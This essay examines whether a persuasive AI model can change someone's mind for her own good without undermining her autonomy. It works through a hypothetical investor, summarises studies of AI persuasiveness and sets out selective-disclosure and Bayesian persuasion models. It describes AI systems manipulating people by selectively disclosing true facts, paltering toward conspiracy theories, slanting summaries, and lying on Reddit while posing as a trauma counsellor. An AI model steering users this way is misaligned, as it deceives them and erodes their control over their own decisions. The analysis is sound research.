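# Can an AI that knows far more than you, and argues far better, persuade you for your own good without undermining your autonomy?

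## What is the worry about a persuader who knows far more than you?

Philosophers have long treated giving reasons as the respectful way to change someone's mind, and threats or trickery as disrespectful. Conversational AI systems complicate that division because a system can offer only true statements and good arguments and still be so far ahead of its listener that she has little chance of checking them. The question is whether such influence leaves her in charge of her own beliefs and choices, even when it is honest and meant for her good.

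Suppose Dana, who is 52, plans to put £60,000 of savings into a friend's restaurant and talks the plan over with an AI assistant. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines such an assistant as an agent that users address in ordinary language and that plans and carries out actions on their behalf. The paper expects people to turn to one "when making long-term plans or choosing life goals". Dana's assistant concludes that the investment is unwise. It is acting for her good, says nothing false and gains nothing either way. It could very probably talk her out of the plan in an evening. The worry is that if it did, Dana would not have made up her own mind.

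To say that software "wants" anything is contentious. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a dispute over whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all, and notes that researchers can instead describe a model's apparent goals through its training and behaviour. That kind of description is enough for Dana's case, in which the assistant's replies reliably tend towards what would be good for her.

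### Persuasion and manipulation

McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, starts from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion: a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person keeps some measure of freedom. If Dana listens to the assistant's case against investing in the restaurant and invests anyway, it has only tried to persuade her. If she comes away keener on the restaurant than before, it has changed her mind but not persuaded her, because it intended the opposite change.

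Some writers use "persuasion" only for giving reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both rational persuasion and manipulation, partly because real conversations mix the two. Its example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. The broader sense is more useful here.

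Rational persuasion, roughly, is changing someone's mind by offering facts and arguments for her to assess. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, whose definition McKenna takes up, spell this out in four conditions:

- the persuader brings it about that the listener adopts some attitude;
- he does so only by giving her reasons for it;
- she adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons;
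- he intends all of this.

The condition about recognising reasons matters most for Dana. The assistant controls what it offers her, but whether she changes her mind because of those reasons depends on her. McKenna points out that a message full of arguments may succeed because of something other than them, such as its fit with the listener's political values. So the assistant could give Dana only reasons and still fail to persuade her rationally.

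Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) belongs in the first group. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weak points in how she decides. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are done openly, and most people call those manipulative too.

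Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He pictures three levers inside a person (belief, desire and emotion), each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should follow what she thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating her means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Someone can do this by lying, but also by saying something true that distracts her or by leaving out something relevant. Noggle counts it as manipulation when a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on salaries. In Dana's case, an assistant would be manipulating her if it brought up a recent health scare so that general anxiety would make her cautious about money, even if everything it said about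 her health were accurate.

These two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same conversation. Suppose the assistant has learned that Dana gives too much weight to whatever she hears first, so it opens with the restaurant's debts, which really are the most important fact. On Noggle's account this looks innocent, because it directs her attention to what matters most. Susser and colleagues have grounds to object, because the assistant has exploited a weakness of hers without her knowledge.

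Manipulating someone can be wrong even when it is meant for their good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation notes that most people find it implausible that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. In the entry's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. He may well be right to do it, but the entry suggests it would still have been better to help her some other way.

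### Beneficence and paternalism

Beneficence is acting for someone else's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* lists scholarships and disaster relief among the common examples, and nobody thinks a scholarship insults the student. Beneficent persuasion aims at the listener's good, and we assume that the assistant is aiming at Dana's.

Whether it is also paternalistic is less clear. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions. One party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise serve her good. The assistant meets the condition about motive. Consent depends on how the conversation began. If Dana asked what it thought of the plan, she agreed to an answer, though perhaps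 not to a whole evening of persuasion. The assistant does not interfere by taking away options, since she can transfer the money whenever she likes. But *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also counts interference with a person's decision-making. Under that definition, an argument that leaves every option open can still be paternalistic if it interferes with how she decides rather than just giving her reasons to consider.

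Dworkin's distinction between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values also applies to Dana. A weak paternalist, in Dworkin's terms, will restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. If Dana expects her money back within two years and the lease makes that impossible, she is wrong about a fact. If she would rather lose the £60,000 than let her friend down, she and the assistant disagree about what matters, and financial calculations can't settle that disagreement.

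### Two accounts of autonomy

Autonomy is self-government, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. On one account, a choice is yours if you endorse it on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls such views "coherentist", because they hold that a person governs herself when what moves her fits with her own point of view. Harry Frankfurt located that point of view in her desires about which desires should move her, and Gary Watson in her judgments about what is worth doing. An addict with no objection to his addiction therefore governs himself, however strong the craving, while one who wishes he could resist the drug does not. In the strict versions, it doesn't matter where a person's attitudes came from or how well informed they are. If Dana keeps her savings in the bank and endorses that decision on reflection, the decision is hers,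 whoever talked her into it.

On the other account, a choice is yours if it responds to reasons that you can assess. John Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Susan Wolf, among others, hold that a person governs herself only if her motives, or the thinking behind them, would respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. John Christman and Alfred Mele focus instead on her reasoning. They say she must be able to test her motives against the rest of what she believes and wants, and to change them if they fail. On this view, someone whose upbringing had removed her ability to question her own attitudes would be governed by whoever brought her up. For Dana, the test is partly whether she would have noticed if the assistant's case against the restaurant had been a bad one.

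Neither account requires a person to decide alone. The judgment she acts on may be that she should follow someone else's advice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy notes.

### Four gaps

The worry about AI persuasion starts from a capability asymmetry, a large gap between persuader and listener. This gap has four parts, and a persuader can have some of these advantages without the others. Dana's accountant knows far more than she does about why restaurants fail, but he sees her once a year. Her sister can tell from a text message when Dana is wavering, but has never read a commercial lease. An AI system may have all four advantages over Dana.

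Knowledge is the most obvious of the four. Jones and Bergen note that training exposes a language model to more facts and points of view than any one person meets. For example, very few people can explain how the greenhouse effect works, but a model has come across the explanation many times. Likewise, the assistant may know of hundreds of restaurants like the friend's, while Dana may know of two or three.

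The worry also concerns skill in argument. Models learn from a great deal of text that people wrote to convince others, and developers can also reward a model directly for convincing its readers. Jones and Bergen compare this with training a program to play Go better than its makers can. They suggest the result might be arguments that work on people in ways the makers do not understand.

The assistant is fast enough to answer each of Dana's doubts before she has finished working out what the doubt is. El-Sayed and colleagues add that a system can adjust its approach in real time to what the user types, and that over a long exchange it can shift someone's view in steps too small to notice. There are also far too many of these conversations for people to review, so nobody else is likely to be reading along.

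The remaining gap is in understanding the listener. An AI can ask Dana questions, store her answers and pick up cues from the way she writes. She may tell it things about money and friendship that she has never told the accountant, and she learns very little about it in return. Experiments can test how much all this affects persuasion.

### The common view and the argument against it

Most people would say that Dana's assistant does nothing wrong as long as it only gives her reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who reports that the standard view in her field has been that "rational persuasion is always permissible", because it appeals to a person's capacity for reason and so respects her as an agent. The idea has Kantian roots. Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, says that a manipulator cares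 about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". An honest adviser who shows Dana the figures is offering her a justification, which she is free to reject.

The argument against the common view accepts most of this and asks what happens when she is no longer able to find it wanting.

1. Giving someone reasons respects her because she is the one who assesses them.
2. If the gap between persuader and listener is large enough, she cannot assess them.
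3. What moves her then is her trust in the persuader, or the persuader's choice of what to say.
4. So the persuader's truthfulness and good intent do not secure her autonomy.

Suppose the assistant tells Dana that most comparable restaurants in her town closed within three years, that the lease favours the landlord, and that her friend's forecast assumes summer trade all year round. All of this is true, and she understands every sentence. She still cannot assess the argument in the sense meant in step 2, because she has no way to tell whether the comparison was fair, what a capable defender of the restaurant would have replied, or which other facts the assistant knew but left out. If she drops the plan, it will be because she thinks the assistant is reliable, or because these three facts were the ones she was given.

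The conclusion leaves open whether something else might secure Dana's autonomy, and it does not imply that the assistant should have kept quiet.

Each step can be challenged in a different way. Someone might object to step 1 that persuasion can be disrespectful even when the person can assess the reasons. A father who bombards his grown daughter with good arguments for law school may be slighting her even though she can judge every one of them, so it matters whether arguing people into what is good for them is disrespectful in itself.

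Step 2 depends on how much better AI systems are at persuading, and on whether the gap has to have this effect. Perhaps developers can limit an AI to arguments in which Dana could spot any flaws, or perhaps a second AI could do the checking that she cannot. Both remedies look least likely to work when the persuader is far beyond any human.

Step 3 is a claim about what moved Dana. The part about the persuader's choice of what to say depends on whether an AI that says only true things can still steer a person. We can also test the claim by asking whether the assistant could have argued Dana into the opposite view by the same honest means. If it could, the merits of the restaurant probably didn't decide the matter.

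The move from step 3 to step 4 assumes that a person who is persuaded by trust loses control. That assumption is open to question if it can be rational to believe an adviser who is usually right, and if a person can defer to such an adviser and still run her own life.

One objection to the argument as a whole is that Dana cannot check her solicitor's reasoning either. If the four steps condemn solicitors and teachers as well as the assistant, at least one step is false or too strong. Even if all four steps are true, step 4 concerns only autonomy. To conclude that the assistant would wrong Dana by persuading her, one also has to weigh her autonomy against the £60,000.

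## How much better than people are AI systems at persuading, and why?

Whether Dana could tell a good argument from a bad one depends partly on how strong a persuader she faces. The most thorough comparison so far between AI systems and skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and preregistered each one by recording their plans before collecting data. The paper came out in June, and a later revision added a follow-up survey.

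### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner who tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

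Most of the human persuaders were chosen for their skill or experience. Besides 132 ordinary members of the public, there were 87 top performers from a three-week persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, and the researchers paid them to study those issues for about eight hours beforehand. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. Everyone except the ordinary members of the public could win £1,000.

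| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. None of this helped much. In a direct comparison, they improved by one point, which could easily be chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead in the table comes from comparing it with the coached debaters in the same experiment. Measured that way, its lead before the coaching was 6.0 points.

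Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and even the best of them, a coached debater, had an effect 4.0 points smaller than the AI's. The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who started out against the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

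In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7p.

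### Why the AI did better

In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to roughly match the debaters' message length and response time. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

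Slowing the AI down also cut the number of fact-checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, differences in the average number of claims accounted statistically for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. People's ratings also fit this explanation. They rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned, but only about 7 points lower for making them feel understood.

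The slowed AI differed from the normal one in length and timing as well as in claims, so the experiment can't show that the claims alone made the difference. Still, the number of claims correlated more closely with persuasion than the number of words did, and it also helped explain why some humans were more persuasive than others. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

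Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why more claims would persuade people more, but their data can't separate them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Which explanation is right matters for autonomy. If Dana weighs each of 37 claims about the restaurant and each one shifts her slightly, she is responding to many reasons. If she thinks "it has an answer to everything, so it must be right", she is relying on an impression of the persuader, as step 3 of the argument against the common view says she will.

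The claim-volume explanation may not hold for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on two American issues, immigration and the minimum wage. GPT-5 shifted support for a policy by 20 percentage points when it had no advice on how to persuade, but by 11 when it was told to rely on information. Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive under the same instruction. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate the strategies chatbots used in 4,790 of the conversations. The use of sources and numbers had almost no relation to how far people moved, while calls to action, such as asking someone to sign a petition, had the strongest. The result for calls to action is hard to interpret, because a chatbot may suggest a petition mostly to people who are already changing their minds. But the drop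 for GPT-5 comes from a randomised comparison, and it suggests that presenting many facts is one effective method among several.

People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. This effect probably helped the AI little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where participants didn't know what they were talking to. Dana knows she is talking to an AI, so she may argue back less than those participants did.

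### Could people judge what they heard?

Participants mostly failed to screen out weak or false claims, which makes the AI's lead more worrying. After each conversation, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and their ratings were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were actually inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones and just as closely associated with a feeling of having learned a lot. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for the truth when models that were free to lie argued for or against conspiracy theories.

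The question about lying is a rough measure, because someone can doubt a figure without thinking her partner invented it. Nobody asked participants to check each claim, and they might have caught more errors if they had been looking. The finding that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive is stronger evidence that participants missed errors, since a claim that someone doubts should not persuade her much.

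This result matters to Dana even though her assistant says nothing false. On one view, a choice is hers only if it responds to reasons she can assess. She would then have to be less convinced by the assistant's claims if they were false, and most participants in these experiments seem to have failed that test.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. It was 7.0 points for those at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points for those at the 75th. This is consistent with the idea that people who can check claims are harder to sway, but the drop is small. Someone at the 75th percentile of an online survey panel is also probably not a specialist, so we can't tell from these experiments how well the AI would have persuaded experts, such as an economist discussing taxes.

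### Is the gap growing?

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI about as persuasive as people on average. The gap that has opened since then comes from improvements in AI, since coaching barely helped even champion debaters.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes one model more persuasive than another. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues in experiments that ended in May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and the total included 42,357 different people.

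Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were small relative to the added computing power. Using ten times as much to train a model added about 1.6 points, at a time when the leading models moved people's opinions by about 10.6 points. Further training after this initial stage could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but differed in their later training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the study's estimate of the gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

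The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasiveness of openly available models by 2.3 points, and made a small one at least as persuasive as GPT-4o had been in August 2024. The gain was only 0.6 points for the leading commercial models.

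Instructions also mattered. A model told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models did worse than with that basic instruction when told to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out her views at length before arguing, though psychologists have recommended both methods to human persuaders.

So a model's size is a poor predictor of how persuasive it will be. A developer could make an assistant noticeably more or less persuasive in a single update, and users would have no obvious way of knowing.

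More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. For the newer of the two versions of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under most instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to concentrate on information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. An honest assistant might therefore be almost as persuasive, as long as it had enough true things to say.

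Chen and colleagues compared two successive generations of newer models. Claude was the most persuasive in both, and Grok was generally the least. For the later generation, the best estimates of the effect ranged from about 19 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 12 for Grok 4. Chen and colleagues also compared the earlier generation with ordinary campaign advertising. On immigration, the chatbots shifted support by 20 percentage points and a video advert by 13.5.

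Part of that lead may come from the format. The chatbot conversations lasted about seven turns, while the advert lasted a minute at most. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message by the same AI, about the same as the chatbots' advantage over the advert. But an earlier study in a similar setting, using an older model, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. The format can't easily explain why the result changed, so the models have probably improved.

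None of these studies includes the latest systems. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) points out that academic work on persuasion lags well behind the models, and that experiments may not bring out everything a model can do. AI's present advantage over people could therefore be larger than any published figure.

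### Doubts about how much this matters

The effects fade over several months. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again, five to ten months after the original conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

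This is a serious limitation for a political campaign that needs voters to stay persuaded until election day. It is less comforting for Dana, who has to decide about the restaurant only once. If she turns her friend down in March, it hardly matters that she would have felt differently by Christmas. She may also go back to the assistant every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or add to it.

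The follow-up also offers some evidence that people had thought about what they heard. The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to fade faster when people form them without much scrutiny, so the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' if it had just overwhelmed listeners with long, rapid messages. This evidence is indirect, and the follow-up was not preregistered, but it counts against the idea that the AI was more persuasive only because it left people no time to think.

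Other sceptics doubt that people will listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that, once the cost of reaching people is included, a campaign using AI would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is cheaper, but not dramatically so. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used a chatbot to text voters, only 1.7% replied. People in experiments, by contrast, have agreed to listen before the conversation begins, and are paid to do so.

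Tadepalli also points to the election results. Republican-aligned groups did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated adverts, but the Democrats did better than the polls had predicted. This doesn't tell us much about conversation, because adverts don't converse with viewers, even when AI makes them. The response rate is better evidence, and it shows that a campaign can have a very persuasive chatbot that almost nobody will talk to.

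But an assistant does not have to find an audience. Dana started the conversation herself because she wanted to know what the assistant thought. An example from Linch suggests that AI can persuade well outside the laboratory when people are willing to listen. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users post their opinions and invite others to change them, and the accounts were more successful at this than about 98% of the forum's human users. They succeeded partly by lying, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor, so the result is weaker evidence of what an honest AI could do.

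The experiments' results also may not apply to a decision like Dana's. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their participants chose to take part and were talking to strangers, and that people who already know and trust each other may persuade differently. Dana has known her friend for years, and a few warm words from him might outweigh many facts about leases. Participants in the experiments could give away at most £1, while Dana has £60,000 at stake, so she has far more reason to check what she hears or wait before deciding. All the conversations took place in writing, which suits an AI better than talking in person would.

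Linch judges AI's overall persuasive ability to be somewhere between that of the median human and that of the median professional. This is consistent with the experiments because Linch is judging something much broader, including building relationships, attracting attention, creating ideologies and deceiving people. AI systems might be mediocre at those things and still be better than a champion debater at changing someone's mind in fifteen minutes of typing, which is the ability that matters in Dana's case.

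We don't know how much more persuasive AI systems could become. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories that human psychology sets hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. If those theories are right, improvements in models will bring smaller and smaller gains in persuasion. So far, experiments have not found such a limit.

### Which of the four gaps the experiments measure

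Most of these experiments compare one persuader with another, while the worry about Dana concerns the gap between her and the persuader. The evidence about listeners is mainly that they failed to notice inaccurate claims and that knowledge protected them modestly. Still, comparing persuaders gives some indication of where the AI's advantages lie.

Speed shows up most clearly, because the researchers took it away and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

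Even without its speed, the AI has an advantage, at least over ordinary people. At human speed, it did as well as debaters who moved opinion by 9.7 points, compared with only 4.7 points for ordinary members of the public. A slower assistant would therefore probably still be much more persuasive than Dana's neighbour.

The experiments can't separate how much of AI's advantage comes from knowledge and how much from skill in argument, because a persuader has to both find a relevant fact and use it well. They may also understate the knowledge gap between an AI and most people. The debaters picked ten policy questions and had weeks to read up on them, and few people who argue with an AI about a commercial lease will have prepared that much.

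These studies measure the gap in understanding of the listener least. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their view. This information added less than half a point on average and never more than one. So knowing a few facts about a stranger doesn't help much. But Dana's assistant may have months of her conversations to draw on, and none of these experiments gave an AI anything like that.

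## Can an AI that says only true things still steer a person?

According to step 3 of the argument against the common view, the assistant's choice of what to tell Dana may be what moves her. Even an honest speaker has to choose, because nobody can mention everything relevant about a restaurant. Selective disclosure means saying only true things while choosing which truths to mention. Simple arithmetic shows how much influence that choice can have.

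### Ten facts about a restaurant

Suppose ten facts bear on whether the friend's restaurant will fail within three years. Five point towards failure, such as the one-sided lease, and five point towards survival, such as the friend's loyal customers. The facts are independent, so learning one doesn't change how much another should count. Dana starts out thinking the chance of failure is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each unfavourable fact doubles the odds of failure and each favourable fact halves them.

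If she hears all ten, the doublings and halvings cancel out. If she hears only the five unfavourable ones, the odds of failure become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, or a probability of 32/33.

| What the assistant mentions | Odds of failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Five unfavourable, three favourable | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Five unfavourable | 32 to 1 | 97% |
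| Five favourable | 1 to 32 | 3% |

The selection that takes her to 80% would probably strike Dana as balanced, since it includes several points in the restaurant's favour.

A well-meaning assistant might mention only the unfavourable facts because it thinks a 50% chance of losing £60,000 is far too high for a 52-year-old, even though Dana would accept those odds to help a friend. She would invest if it told her all ten facts, but by telling her only the five unfavourable ones, it can get her to keep her savings without saying anything false.

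Knowing more facts lets the assistant steer Dana further by choosing which ones to mention, even if it mentions no more of them. Suppose that Dana will listen to only five facts, and that one fact in ten is strong enough to double or halve the odds, while the rest shift them by a factor of 1.2. Her sister knows ten facts on each side, so she has one strong unfavourable fact and must add four weak ones. Together they take Dana to 81%. The assistant knows fifty on each side, so it can use five strong ones and take her to 97%. In both cases, hearing the full set of facts would have left her at 50%.

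The facts Dana already knows protect her, because nobody can withhold them from her. If she had already known three of the five favourable facts in the original example, hearing the five unfavourable ones would have taken her only to 80%.

Real facts are rarely independent. A short lease is bad news on its own, but good news if the friend hopes to move to a bigger site. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, proved that finding a set of true facts that will push a listener's belief past a given threshold is NP-complete. A solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Some cases are easy, including the ten facts above. In harder ones, a persuader who can search through more combinations has an advantage that the listener may not notice. The listener can quickly check that the facts she has heard support the conclusion, but that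 doesn't tell her whether a different selection would have supported the opposite one.

### What language models do with true facts

Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, using only truthful arguments. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants' belief in them still rose by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points when the model wasn't told to be truthful. About 6% of the model's claims were false, but that doesn't seem to explain the result, because belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. A model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two truths side by side so that they imply something false.

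The instruction to be truthful did help. In about 15% of the conversations the model failed to argue for the conspiracy theory, often because it started by giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective as before. So truthfulness makes it harder, but not impossible, to lead people to a false conclusion.

The model in that experiment had to defend whatever theory it was given, true or false. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, looked at more ordinary goals, such as a university's wish to enrol students. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against, and asked 12 versions of language models to summarise the facts for the person deciding. Each model wrote one summary with neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution that wanted a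 particular outcome.

The institution's goal barely changed which facts the models included. On average, they included more than 98% of both favourable and unfavourable facts in either case. But all 12 described the facts in language that suited the institution, for instance by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". Eleven also showed a statistically significant tendency to move favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones. Someone who checked only that the summary was true and complete would have missed this. For most models, the slant almost vanished in legal scenarios, so it isn't inevitable.

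The study doesn't show that models seldom leave things out, because a short summary has room for six facts and these models had little need to choose. Dana's assistant may know thousands. Its goal is also her good rather than an institution's, and the study didn't test whether such a goal has the same effect.

### Persuading a judge who knows where the evidence came from

In the ten-fact example, Dana takes what she hears at face value. A shrewder listener would remember that someone chose the facts. But a persuader can influence even a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what method he uses. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge.

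The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order. By law, he must report the full result.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results look like this:

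| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge works out that the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants this way, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

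She makes no error of reasoning. If she is rational, her possible beliefs after the investigation must average out to the belief she began with, and they do. 60% of the time she thinks guilt is 50% likely, which is just enough for her to convict. The other 40% of the time she is certain the defendant is innocent, and acquits. Her average belief in guilt is therefore still 30%. The prosecutor gains by making the evidence of guilt no stronger than a conviction requires, so that she convicts as often as possible.

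Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a general method for finding the most a persuader can achieve. If you graph his payoff against the listener's belief and stretch a string tightly over the top, the string's height at her starting belief is the best result he can get. Here his payoff is zero until her belief in guilt reaches 50%, and one from there on. The string rises in a straight line from zero at 0% to one at 50%, so at 30% its height is 0.6.

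The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge no worse off by her own standard. If she acquitted everyone without an investigation, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With his investigation she is right about 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, which is also 70. A rational listener who understands the evidence is never worse off on average for hearing it, because she can always ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in real life, limited rationality may be the reason. But a full investigation would have made the judge right every time, so the prosecutor has taken all the benefit. The result shows that someone can steer a rational listener without lying to her or hiding the method, and that she may get far less from listening than he could have given her.

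An assistant that does its own research is rather like the prosecutor, because it decides what to look up. If Dana thought the restaurant had a 30% chance of failing and would pull out if that chance reached 50%, an assistant could design its research so that she pulled out 60% of the time. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applied this theory to language models and found that they select what to disclose in increasingly adaptive ways, much as earlier research describes.

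Good intentions help here only if the assistant also shares Dana's values. If it valued every outcome exactly as she does, and she reasoned perfectly, it could do no better than to tell her everything. In another example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a lobbyist does best by revealing everything when his aims are close enough to a politician's, and nothing when they are far apart. An assistant can aim at Dana's good and still put more weight on protecting her savings than she does, which gives it a reason to withhold information.

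### Can a wary listener read silence as bad news?

Economists have a classic reply to worries about selective disclosure. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces it to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. In these models, the speaker must tell the truth but can leave things out, and the listener assumes the worst about anything omitted.

*Silence is Safest* (2018), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, sets out the reasoning for companies. The company with the best news reveals it. Investors then know that a silent company does not have the best news, so the company with the second-best news reveals its own. This repeats until every company has disclosed its news, a process economists call unravelling.

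The same reasoning could protect Dana. Suppose she knows that the assistant has exactly ten facts of equal weight and is steering her away from investing. It tells her five unfavourable facts and stops. It would have mentioned a sixth if it had one, so the other five must be favourable, and she goes back to 50%.

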